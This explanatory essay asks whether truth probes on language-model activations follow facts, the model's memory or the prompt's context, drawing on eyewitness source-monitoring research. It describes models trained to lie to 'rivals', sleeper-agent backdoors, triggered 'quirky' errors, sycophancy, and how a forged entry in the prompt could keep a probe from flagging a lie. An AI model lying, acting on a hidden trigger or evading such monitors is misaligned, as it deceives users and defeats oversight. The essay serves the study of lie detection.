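# Does a truth probe track the world, the model's memory, or the supplied context?

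## What a truth probe is, and three things its verdict could mean

A truth probe is a classifier, usually linear, that takes the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a statement and outputs a verdict on whether the statement is true. Researchers build probes because a model's own answers are an uncertain guide to what it has learned. A model sometimes outputs a falsehood because its training never supplied the right information, and sometimes despite having that information, for instance because the prompt asks for a falsehood. In the second case, a probe might recover the truth if the internal numbers still carry a trace of it.

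The best-known early probes date from 2022 and 2023. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) fitted a probe without true/false labels by searching for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite verdicts. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on labelled statements and reached 71% to 83% average accuracy on topics it had not seen. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that in larger models a linear probe carries over well from one topic to another. The papers variously call their target latent knowledge, internal belief or factuality. These are different things, and a high accuracy figure does not show which of them a probe has found.

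### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta that probe studies often use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at each token, which every layer updates, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The values it takes for a particular input are called activations.

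Attention heads and blocks called MLPs both write to the vector. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads mainly move information from one token position to another, while MLPs transform features and often retrieve facts stored in the model's weights. This matters for truth probes because, by the end of a sentence, the vector can hold both information that attention carried over from earlier in the prompt and information that the MLPs supplied from the weights. These are added together in the same 4,096 numbers, with nothing to mark where each part came from.

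### Fitting a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used a typical method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They ran 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false, through the model. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream at the last token, the full stop, because each token can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last can draw on the whole sentence. They subtracted the average activation, fitted a probe to 70% of the statements and kept the other 30% for testing.

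The probe itself is a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation *h*. Its score is the product *w·h*: multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. In the logistic version the score becomes a probability,

p(true) = σ(*w·h*), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and a fitting procedure adjusts *w* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. With a toy activation of (2, −1) and weights of (0.5, 3), the score is 1 − 3 = −2 and the probability of "true" about 0.12. The vector *w* is the truth direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

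The difference-of-means version needs no fitting procedure at all. It sets *w* = μ₊ − μ₋, the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark give a reason to prefer it. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and some unrelated feature along another, at a slant to it. Logistic regression, which rewards nothing but clean separation of the labels, tilts *w* to cancel the interference and so stops pointing along the direction anyone wanted. The difference of means stays put, provided the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. (Where the test data resemble the training data, they correct for the slant by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives a better boundary and leaves the candidate direction intact.)

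To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, they added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model moved from FALSE towards TRUE. On their scale, 0 is no effect and 1 is the confidence that a true statement gets. With directions fitted on city statements, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 0.13 for the logistic version and 0.77 for the difference of means, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55 and 0.58. The choice of method therefore mattered much less in the larger model on this test. These results are good evidence that the direction influences the model's output, but they don't show where the information along that direction came from.

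### Reading the score: AUROC

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and −1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

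An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues found that probes fitted on plain city statements in layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on those statements but had an AUROC near 0 on sentences with "not" in them, so these probes had not picked up truth.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a model's weights at random and then fitted probes to it. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the signal comes from what the model learned; a simple probe could not manufacture it from random activations. But we cannot tell from a high AUROC what the signal is. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. The experiment used a difference-of-means direction built from "yes" and "no" answers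 to a question about doing something dangerous. The data contained no triggers, yet the direction picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

AUROC also depends only on how the probe ranks statements, whereas a verdict on a single sentence needs a threshold, and thresholds transfer poorly between settings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted a probe on bare statements. When the statements appeared in chat format, the probe kept its direction but its zero point moved, so the paper reports gaps between scores rather than the scores themselves.

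### World, memory and context

The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false (the capital is Canberra), though many people believe it. When a probe gives it a low score, the score could be tracking any of three things.

A probe's verdict could track three things. The first is the world, meaning the facts. The second is the model's memory, also called parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. Researchers measure memory by what the model answers without supporting text. For example, *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) keeps a test question only if every model in the study repeatedly answers it correctly from memory alone. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts a fact as known if the model reproduces it consistently. The third is the context, which is everything in the prompt, including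 retrieved documents, the user's claims and earlier turns of the conversation. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts the model's memory.

Bao and colleagues make a related distinction between factuality, which is agreement with the world, and contextual truthfulness, which is agreement with a source in the prompt. They point out that faithfully repeating a false document is acceptable by the contextual standard but fails the factual one.

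The Sydney sentence may appear on its own, after an accurate encyclopedia entry, or after a forged entry in which Sydney is the capital. The model's memory may also be wrong, so that it answers "Sydney" every time someone asks. Memory can also be outdated. Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019, so an accurate news report in the prompt will contradict the memory of a model whose training text ends in 2018.

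| Statement and circumstances | Verdict if the probe follows the world | Verdict if it follows memory | Verdict if it follows context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney", alone; the model recalls Canberra | false | false | none |
| The same, after an accurate entry | false | false | false |
| The same, after a forged entry naming Sydney | false | false | true |
| The same, alone; the model misremembers Sydney | false | true | none |
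| "The capital of Burundi is Gitega", after an accurate report; the model recalls Bujumbura | true | false | true |

When the entry in the prompt is accurate, the world, the model's memory and the context all agree, so no amount of such data can show which of them a probe has learned to track (statisticians call this aliasing). With a forged entry, the context disagrees with memory, but the world and memory still agree. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* has the same limit, because the remembered answer is always correct and the supplied text always supports a wrong one. Distinguishing the world from memory requires things the model gets wrong, which most truth-probe datasets deliberately exclude. Azaria and Mitchell required their statements to rest on information in the model's training data, and Marks and Tegmark used only statements that their models were very likely to understand.

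The world column needs careful reading because a probe has no access to the world. Activations depend only on the weights and the prompt, so any fact a probe detects must have come from one of those. If a probe followed the world where the model misremembers, that would mean the weights hold evidence for Canberra that the model's answers don't reflect. This is possible, since activations can contain more information than the output reveals. Burns and colleagues found that their probe answered questions somewhat more accurately than the models did when asked directly, 71.2% against 67.2% on average. But if the training text gave only Sydney as the capital, no probe could recover Canberra from the weights.

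A model's memory can also hold more than one answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this intra-memory conflict. It occurs when the training data represent a fact in contradictory ways, and it can make a model's answers unstable. The paper predicts it mainly for facts that change or that people dispute. For example, training text from before and after 2019 will name different cities as the capital of Burundi.

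Real probes may well follow a mixture. The residual stream is a sum, so the score *w·h* is too, with one term for each component that wrote to the vector. These terms do not divide cleanly into context and memory, because attention also carries forward what MLPs wrote at earlier tokens. A forged entry could push the score towards "true" through attention while the MLPs push it back, and the total might shift without crossing the threshold. The size of the shift is therefore worth reporting as well as the verdict.

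The forged entry should also be compared with an irrelevant document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites tests by Cheng and others on six models, which did not use the answer learned in training more than 60% of the time when an irrelevant passage came before the question. For example, a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* may fail to do so after a passage about medieval poetry. If any added text can disrupt recall this much, a change in the probe's score after a forged entry is not yet evidence that the probe follows the entry's claim.

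Some early experiments found that wrong answers to other questions in the prompt had little effect on probes. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy in its answers, while the probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Bao and colleagues found that their probes gave about the same results on exam questions preceded by five worked examples, whether three of the examples were wrong or all five were correct. These results don't show that probes ignore the context, because nothing in the prompts asserted the statement under test.

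A truth probe could also track something other than these three candidates. Marks and Tegmark concede that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot tell truth from "commonly believed", and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that its probes may track coherence or likelihood. Most of these alternatives are probably best treated as versions of memory, since a model learns what people commonly believe from its training text.

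### What a lie detector would need

Anyone who wants to use a truth probe as a lie detector needs to know whether it tracks the world, the model's memory, or the supplied context. Under the definition Bao and colleagues adopt, a false answer is a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one, so a lie detector has to judge answers against the model's memory. A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital is mistaken if it misremembers and lying if it recalls Canberra, but a probe that tracked the world would flag both answers in the same way. That is fine for fact-checking, but someone trying to find out whether a model deceives its users needs to tell the two problems apart because their remedies are very different.

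*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses the same question in its prompt, "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?", and finds that the model begins to form the lie in the middle layers, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. Catching this lie is an obvious test for a probe, but passing it would not show whether the probe tracks the world or the model's memory, because the model's memory is correct. The prompt also gives no competing answer, since it contains an instruction to lie but no claim about Canberra or Sydney.

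A probe that followed context would fail in a more worrying way. If the forged entry were in the prompt and a model that still recalls Canberra answered "Sydney", the probe would score the answer as true, so whoever planted the falsehood would also have kept the probe from detecting it. The same would happen if the false claim came from the user and the model went along with it, which is known as sycophancy. Yet an operator of a system that summarises documents would want to check exactly this agreement with the supplied text.

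Using the model's memory as the standard also has a drawback. A model that answers "Gitega" after being given the accurate report about Burundi is correct, but a probe that tracked its outdated memory would mark the answer as false. In a system that retrieves current documents because the model's training is out of date, the probe would wrongly flag the answers that retrieval had corrected.

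## How psychologists study memory for the source of a claim

Eyewitness reports have a similar ambiguity. A witness who reports a yield sign may have seen one at the scene or read about one afterwards, and the report alone does not show which. Starting in the 1970s, psychologists designed memory tests to separate these possibilities. They found that people with the same experience can look misled or accurate depending on how researchers ask the question.

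### The source-monitoring framework

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the framework that much of this research uses. It defines source monitoring as the processes involved in "making attributions about the origins of memories, knowledge, and beliefs". The source might be a person, a newspaper, a dream or one's own reasoning. Judging where a claim came from is a separate task from judging whether it is familiar or whether it is true.

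Psychologists' central idea is that a memory rarely includes a record of its source, so people infer the source from the memory's qualities, such as how much sound, colour, place, time or feeling it contains. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a remembered news story with sound but no pictures, which a person might attribute to radio rather than television. One version of this inference is a weighted combination of the memory's features, and a linear probe computes its score the same way. Both will make errors when a feature that usually accompanies one source occurs with another.

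Reality monitoring, a term Johnson and Raye introduced in 1981, is the special case of source monitoring that involves distinguishing what one imagined or thought from what one perceived. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that memories of imagined events typically have less perceptual detail and more traces of deliberate mental effort. But the two kinds overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. In one experiment, people who heard "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" later remembered hearing "needle", presumably because the word was familiar from having thought of it while listening.

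People make most source judgements quickly. Sometimes they check more slowly, as when someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party but also recalls that Frank was out of town. Johnson and Mitchell add that people check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences, and that the same mechanisms produce both accurate and inaccurate judgements.

Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, describe recognition as possible when a memory is still poorly differentiated, whereas naming its source requires a more complete memory. A person can therefore be sure they have met a claim before without remembering where.

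### Did misleading information overwrite the memory?

The misinformation effect is people's tendency to report misleading information they received after an event as part of the event. In a 1978 experiment, Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign, then asked some of them a question that mentioned the wrong sign. On a later test with pairs of slides, these people were less likely than the others to choose the slide they had seen.

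Loftus concluded that the new information had overwritten the old memory. In *And That's the Way It Was?*, a master's thesis that reviews the dispute, Nuest (1993) compares this to saving an edited file under its old name. Another of Loftus's experiments seemed to show a memory that had only partly changed. People who had seen a green car and then read about a blue one tended to pick blue or blue-green from a wheel of 30 colours. Critics replied that the participants might have been deliberately compromising between what they saw and what they read.

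Christiaansen and Ochalek found in 1983 that the misinformation effect disappeared when they warned misled participants, 45 minutes after a slide show, that the accompanying text had been misleading. This suggests that the misinformation had not destroyed the original memory, since a destroyed memory could not be recovered. Nuest points out that 45 minutes may have been too short for the misleading version to become fixed in memory.

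In 1985, McCloskey and Zaragoza raised the more basic objection that the usual test could produce a misinformation effect even if nobody's memory had changed. In their version, misled participants saw a hammer and then read about a screwdriver, but the test offered a choice between the hammer and a wrench. They did as well as participants who hadn't been misled.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of options matters. Suppose 40% of participants remember the hammer. On the usual test, which offers a hammer and a screwdriver, the other 60% of the control group guess and half of them are right, so the group scores 70%. In the misled group, suppose 30% have forgotten the hammer but remember reading about a screwdriver, and choose that. Only the remaining 30% guess, so the group scores 40% + 15% = 55%. This is 15 points below the control group, even though the text erased no one's memory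 of the hammer. The modified test replaces the screwdriver with a wrench, so everyone who has forgotten the hammer must guess, and both groups score 70%. If the text had instead erased the hammer from the memory of half of those who remembered it, the misled group would score only 60%, so the modified test could detect the loss.

In *The Fate of Memory*, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) called the no-impairment view plausible but questioned whether the modified test was sensitive enough. The arithmetic supports their doubt. If only 10% of participants remember the hammer to begin with, erasing half of those memories lowers the score from 55% to 52.5%, a drop that a small experiment would easily miss. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, a meta-analysis by Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), found that the modified test can produce a misinformation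 effect, and that studies which found one had higher recognition rates.

Other researchers changed the materials or the form of the answer. In 1989, Chandler used sections of the same lily pond, which are much harder to tell apart than tools, and found an effect on the modified test. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, replaced the choice between two items with separate yes/no questions. According to Nuest, participants in this study and three others from that year answered too quickly and confidently to have been guessing.

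Misleading information therefore sometimes impairs the original memory, but much of the effect first reported could have come from people guessing, trusting the text or wanting to please the experimenter. According to Nuest, even Loftus had come to think by 1989 that people accepting the misinformation explained the results better than the misinformation overwriting their memories.

### Asking for the source

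In their 1989 experiments, Lindsay and Johnson varied the question they asked participants. Everyone looked at a picture and then read a description of it, which was accurate for half of them and mentioned objects that were not in the picture for the other half. Some participants then took a yes/no test of whether each object had appeared in the picture. The others had to say whether they remembered each object from the picture, the text, both or neither.

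The misinformation effect appeared on the yes/no test but not on the source test. The yes/no participants may have misunderstood "present in the picture" and said yes to objects they knew they had only read about. Lindsay and Johnson therefore ran a second experiment that asked what people remembered seeing, and they removed wording from the source test that might have served as a warning. They got the same result.

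Nuest repeated the experiment with a week's delay and found that the source test still prevented the effect. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* used a similar design with 128 older people and also found an effect on the yes/no test but not on the source test. The simplest explanation is that participants still had information distinguishing the text from the picture, but that the yes/no question let them answer from familiarity without using it.

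These experiments show that people can know where a false detail came from and still endorse it when they aren't asked for its source. They do not settle the overwriting dispute, because the misleading text mentioned objects that were not in the picture, so there was often no original detail to overwrite.

### Separating detection, source knowledge and guessing

A correct answer on a source test could be a lucky guess. In *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (1990), Batchelder and Riefer introduced models that estimate how much of a person's performance comes from recognising an item, from knowing its source and from guessing. "Multinomial" means that there are several categories of answer. *An Analysis of Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* (Slotnick, Klein and colleagues, 2000) presents the model as a tree, where multiplying the probabilities along the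 branches gives a probability for each answer.

For an object that appeared only in the text, the chance of the correct answer "text" is

P("text") = D·d + D·(1 − d)·a + (1 − D)·b·g.

*D* is the chance of recognising the object as old, and *d* is the chance of then knowing its source. If the person recognises it without knowing its source, *a* is the chance of guessing "text". If the person fails to recognise it, *b* is the chance of guessing that it is old, and *g* is the chance of then guessing "text". The same tree gives the chance of every wrong answer, and researchers choose the values that best fit the table of responses. A later version by Bayen and colleagues adds a parameter for recognising that an object is new.

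Suppose that *D* is 0.8 and the other four values are all 0.5, for both text and picture objects. The three terms are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, so the person correctly answers "text" 65% of the time. A second person remembers the source half as often (*d* = 0.25) but guesses "text" for two-thirds of the objects they recognize without remembering the source. Their terms are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.05, which also add up to 65%, so accuracy on one source can't show how well someone remembers sources. The two people differ only on objects from the picture, where the first is right 65% of the time and the second 45%.

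Guesses also follow what people already know. Wulff (2020), in *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing*, describes an experiment by Kuhlmann and others in which a young and an old speaker made equal numbers of statements typical of young and old people. When participants could not remember who had made a statement, they tended to pick the speaker whose age fitted it. Similarly, a probe meant to identify the source of a model's answer could score well by recognising the answer's subject if, in its training data, the answers from documents are mostly about recent events and the answers from memory are mostly about geography.

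Critics object that the model treats knowing a source as all or nothing. Slotnick and colleagues tested this assumption in three experiments. In the first, 24 students heard 80 words, half in a male voice and half in a female one, and later used seven-point scales to rate how confident they were about who had spoken each word. The researchers then plotted correct attributions against false ones as the confidence threshold moved, which gives the receiver operating characteristic curve whose area AUROC measures. The all-or-nothing account predicts a straight line, but the students' curves bent, as they should if source memory comes in degrees.

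Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994) had answered an earlier critic in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, defending the model as a good approximation and questioning whether standard curves of this kind suit source judgements. The graded account seems more natural for truth probes, because a probe's score is already a number on a scale. Under either account, someone testing a probe has to separate how well it distinguishes two sources from how readily it favours one of them.

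### From witnesses to language models

In a knowledge conflict, a model's weights play the part of the witness's original memory, and the prompt plays the part of the later information. The probe corresponds to the format of the test. Suppose a model recalls Canberra as Australia's capital and then reads a forged entry naming Sydney. Each of the witness tests has a rough counterpart:

| Question to a witness | Counterpart for the model |
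|---|---|
| Yes/no: did you see a screwdriver? | Does a truth probe score "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true? |
| Modified test: hammer or wrench? | Does the probe score Canberra above Melbourne, a wrong answer the entry does not mention? |
| Source test: picture, text, both or neither? | Can a source probe, or the model itself, tell whether the answer came from memory or from the prompt? |

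A shift towards Sydney on the yes/no version could occur even if the signal for Canberra remained. Comparing Canberra's score with Melbourne's would be more informative. If Canberra still scored well above Melbourne, the activations would contain evidence for the remembered answer, however highly the probe scored Sydney.

The comparison is limited because reading a prompt does not change a model's weights. A forged entry therefore cannot overwrite the stored fact in the way Loftus proposed for human memory. It can only change what the model retrieves and how the model uses it. Also, a witness can't reread the misleading text during the test, but a model's attention heads can copy from the forged entry for as long as it remains in the context. A model could therefore identify the source of "Sydney" by finding the word in the prompt, without anything resembling source memory.

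A fact stored in a model's weights may have no recoverable source. Training adjusts the same weights on many documents, and a model can learn that Canberra is Australia's capital without storing which of them mentioned it. People's general knowledge is often similar, since few could say where they learned that fact. A probe that separates memory from context might therefore work mainly by detecting whether the prompt contains the answer, and classify everything else as memory.

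Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, suggests that language models preserve little information about where something came from. Chauvet gave a small model, Mistral-7B, words to memorise and then tested it with associated and rhyming cues. In many failures, the model produced a word that was not on the list, often one strongly associated with the cue from its earlier training. But the experiment measured recall and never asked the model for a source, so the claim about source information is speculative.

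A source question prompts a witness to examine the memory more carefully, but fitting a different probe to the same activations changes only what the researcher reads from them. Asking the model where a claim came from is closer to Lindsay and Johnson's experiment, because a new question in the prompt can change the model's computation.

### Reality-monitoring tests of language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) asked such questions of six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. In each trial, the model either received a pair of words and copied the second, or received one word and produced a partner for it. It then had to label the second word as external (supplied by the user) or internal (its own).

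In the first experiment, the question came straight after the word. All six models identified their own words 100% of the time, but Ranjan and colleagues call this trivial because the word was still in view. Results for supplied words varied more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 got 94.4% right when it did the whole task in one turn and 100% when the task ran over several. The smallest model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, got 47.9% right over several turns. Many errors started with a model failing to copy the supplied word and writing one of its own instead. Copying failures don't explain all the errors, however, because even when Gemma copied correctly, its accuracy was only 53.5% over several turns, compared with 100% in the single-turn version.

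The second experiment delayed the source questions until the model had worked through 10 or 20 pairs. Half of the 4,800 runs gave feedback after each answer. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76.3% of supplied words and 38.5% of their own. According to Ranjan and colleagues, the source-monitoring framework predicts this advantage for supplied words, since perceived items should have richer features.

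A bias towards answering "external" explains much of it more simply. The two figures average about 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One Gemma version labelled all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Most models also had a *d′* near zero. *d′* is a standard measure of how well answers distinguish two categories. Zero means not at all, and negative values mean that the labels are swapped. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a *d′* of 2.01 in the shorter runs and 1.62 in the longer ones.

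Feedback made the averages nearly equal, at 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for the models' own, but individual models changed very differently. In the shorter runs, Gemma 3 12B's *d′* fell to −0.95, so it was telling the sources apart and tending to swap their labels. Llama 3.3's *d′* rose to 2.28, but its confidence became a worse-than-chance guide to which of its answers were correct (AUROC 0.34).

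The delayed questions came in the same conversation as the word pairs, so the earlier turns were still available to the model, whereas a witness can no longer see the scene. Poor performance here looks more like a failure to use available text than like forgetting. The experiment also did not test whether a model can tell if a fact came from its weights or from the prompt. A model's "internal" word was one it had written earlier in the conversation, so that word was also part of the context by the time of the test.

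Ranjan and colleagues tested only the models' answers, and they note that explaining the failures will require studying activations. A model that names the wrong source may still represent the right one internally, and probing methods such as Computational Reality Monitoring examine this possibility.

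## Why ordinary training data cannot show what a probe has learned

In ordinary training data, the state of the world, the model's memory and the supplied context agree, so a probe can fit the data by tracking any of them. A simple calculation with two of these signals shows that probes can fit such data equally well and still give opposite verdicts when the signals conflict.

### Two signals and one label

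Let *M* be +1 if the model's memory supports a statement and −1 if it contradicts it, and let *C* be the same for the context. Suppose a probe adds the two up with weights *a* and *b*,

score = *aM* + *bC*,

and calls a statement true when the score is positive. If memory and context agree with the label on every fitting example, a true statement scores *a* + *b* and a false one −(*a* + *b*). Any two weights with a positive sum classify all the examples correctly.

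A probe with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3 gives true statements a score of 1 and false ones a score of −1. A probe with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7 gives the same scores, so both have an AUROC of 1.0, including on held-out statements of the same kind.

Now suppose a model recalls Canberra as Australia's capital, but a forged entry naming Sydney comes before the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Memory supports the sentence (*M* = +1) and the context contradicts it (*C* = −1). The first probe scores the sentence 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and classifies it as true. The second scores it −0.4 and classifies it as false. In any conflict the score is (*a* − *b*)*M*, so only conflict cases reveal the sign of *a* − *b*, which determines whether the probe follows memory or context.

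Bare statements constrain the probe even less. With no context, *C* is 0 and the score is just *aM*, so *b* could have any value. Bao and colleagues describe probes fitted on factual statements as targeting knowledge in the model's parameters, and they test knowledge supplied in the prompt separately. They need the separate test because fitting a probe without context doesn't limit how it will respond to context later.

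A fitting procedure still returns only one probe, and the relative size of the signals can determine which one. Suppose memory moves the activation 3 units along one direction, and context moves it 2 units along a perpendicular direction. On examples where memory and context agree, the average true and average false activations differ by 6 units along the memory direction and 4 along the context direction. A difference-of-means probe then scores a new activation as 6 × 3*M* + 4 × 2*C*, or 18*M* + 8*C*, where *M* and *C* are +1 for true and −1 for false. When the two disagree, the probe follows memory because the memory signal is larger. If the sizes were swapped, the probe would follow context, with the same accuracy on the fitting data.

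### Objections from 2023

Critics raised versions of this problem soon after the first truth probes appeared. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, although their training data did not cover that topic. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37% to 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts to between 53% and 60%.

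Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that better datasets could remove every such confusion. Researchers need labels that nobody disputes, so they choose sentences whose truth is easy to check. Most of the true ones are also commonly believed, socially acceptable to assert and present in textbooks. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do as well on these sentences as one that detected truth. Adding little-known truths to the data would help with that confusion, but people mostly want a truth probe for claims whose truth they don't already know.

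Unsupervised probes seemed to offer a way around labels. Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search, pushes the probabilities for a statement and its negation, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, to add up to 1 without both sitting at 0.5. It minimises

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy this test perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term is then (1 − *h* − 1 + *h*)² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, the probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and most had learned to detect the negation.

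The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the search will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues took movie reviews and added a statement, chosen at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. Unsupervised probes on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the wrong answer she would have given.

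Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the first result may simply have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. They also report that logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all their experiments. This makes sense for the movie reviews, because Alice was right only half the time, so a probe that tracked her opinion would have fit the labels poorly. If she had always been right, the labels could not have distinguished her opinion from the correct answer.

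A probe can learn the intended signal even when its training data does not distinguish that signal from others. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually tracked the model's latent knowledge rather than its output. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts.

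### The ally and rival game

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied the problem in a game simple enough to control every label. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters on every trial, so no letter always means 1.

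Jayabahu recorded four labels for each trial. Here the flag is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1:

| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | the answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | whether the prescribed letter is the earlier (0) or later (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | the model's actual answer, translated back into a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

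On ally trials truth and action are always equal, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Fitting a truth probe on these trials is exactly the same calculation as fitting a probe for the prescribed answer, and it returns the same weights. On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the labels reverses the result of every pairwise comparison behind the AUROC. For a probe fitted on ally trials and tested on rival trials, this gives

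AUROC for truth + AUROC for action = 1.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone and would hold for any model, so Jayabahu used it only to check the code. It is useful for interpreting low scores, because a truth probe with an AUROC near 0 detects the answer the game prescribes almost perfectly.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Jayabahu trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial tested. Probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. At the final layer, the truth probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. On its own, this result could suggest that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth.

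But Jayabahu also fitted a truth probe on ally and rival trials together, so that truth and action did not always agree in the fitting data. This probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs, so a linear probe could still read the secret bit. The ally-fitted probe had also ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers, and its ranking reversed only at later ones.

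Reversing the sign of the ally-fitted probe would also fix its ranking of rival trials, but it would then rank ally trials backwards. The mixed probe had to fit truth labels for both roles. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can fit both, because the prescribed answer matches the truth for allies and contradicts it for rivals. The probe must have used some other trace of the bit. But Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's held-out scores on ally trials, so we don't know that it worked equally well for both roles.

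The same ambiguity had different outcomes in other models. One Llama-3.1-8B run and one Mistral-7B run learned to tell allies the truth but to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes fitted on their ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. A second Llama run, with a different step size and batch size, learned to lie to rivals, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.056. The fitting labels had the same structure in all three cases, so no one could have predicted from them which probes would reverse.

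The first two models each give the same answer whatever the value of the bit. Because the bit is 1 about half the time, their answers are false on 46.5% and 53.5% of rival trials, so they also appear to lie moderately often. Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate of lying separately for each value of the bit, which would make the constant answers obvious.

### Refitted and frozen probes

When researchers compare two prompts or two versions of a model, they can fit a new probe for each condition or use one frozen probe for all of them. If they fit new probes, a difference in AUROC might come from the model's activations or from the probes themselves.

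Jayabahu tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. Truth probes refitted on each instruction's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted under one instruction and then frozen, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14.

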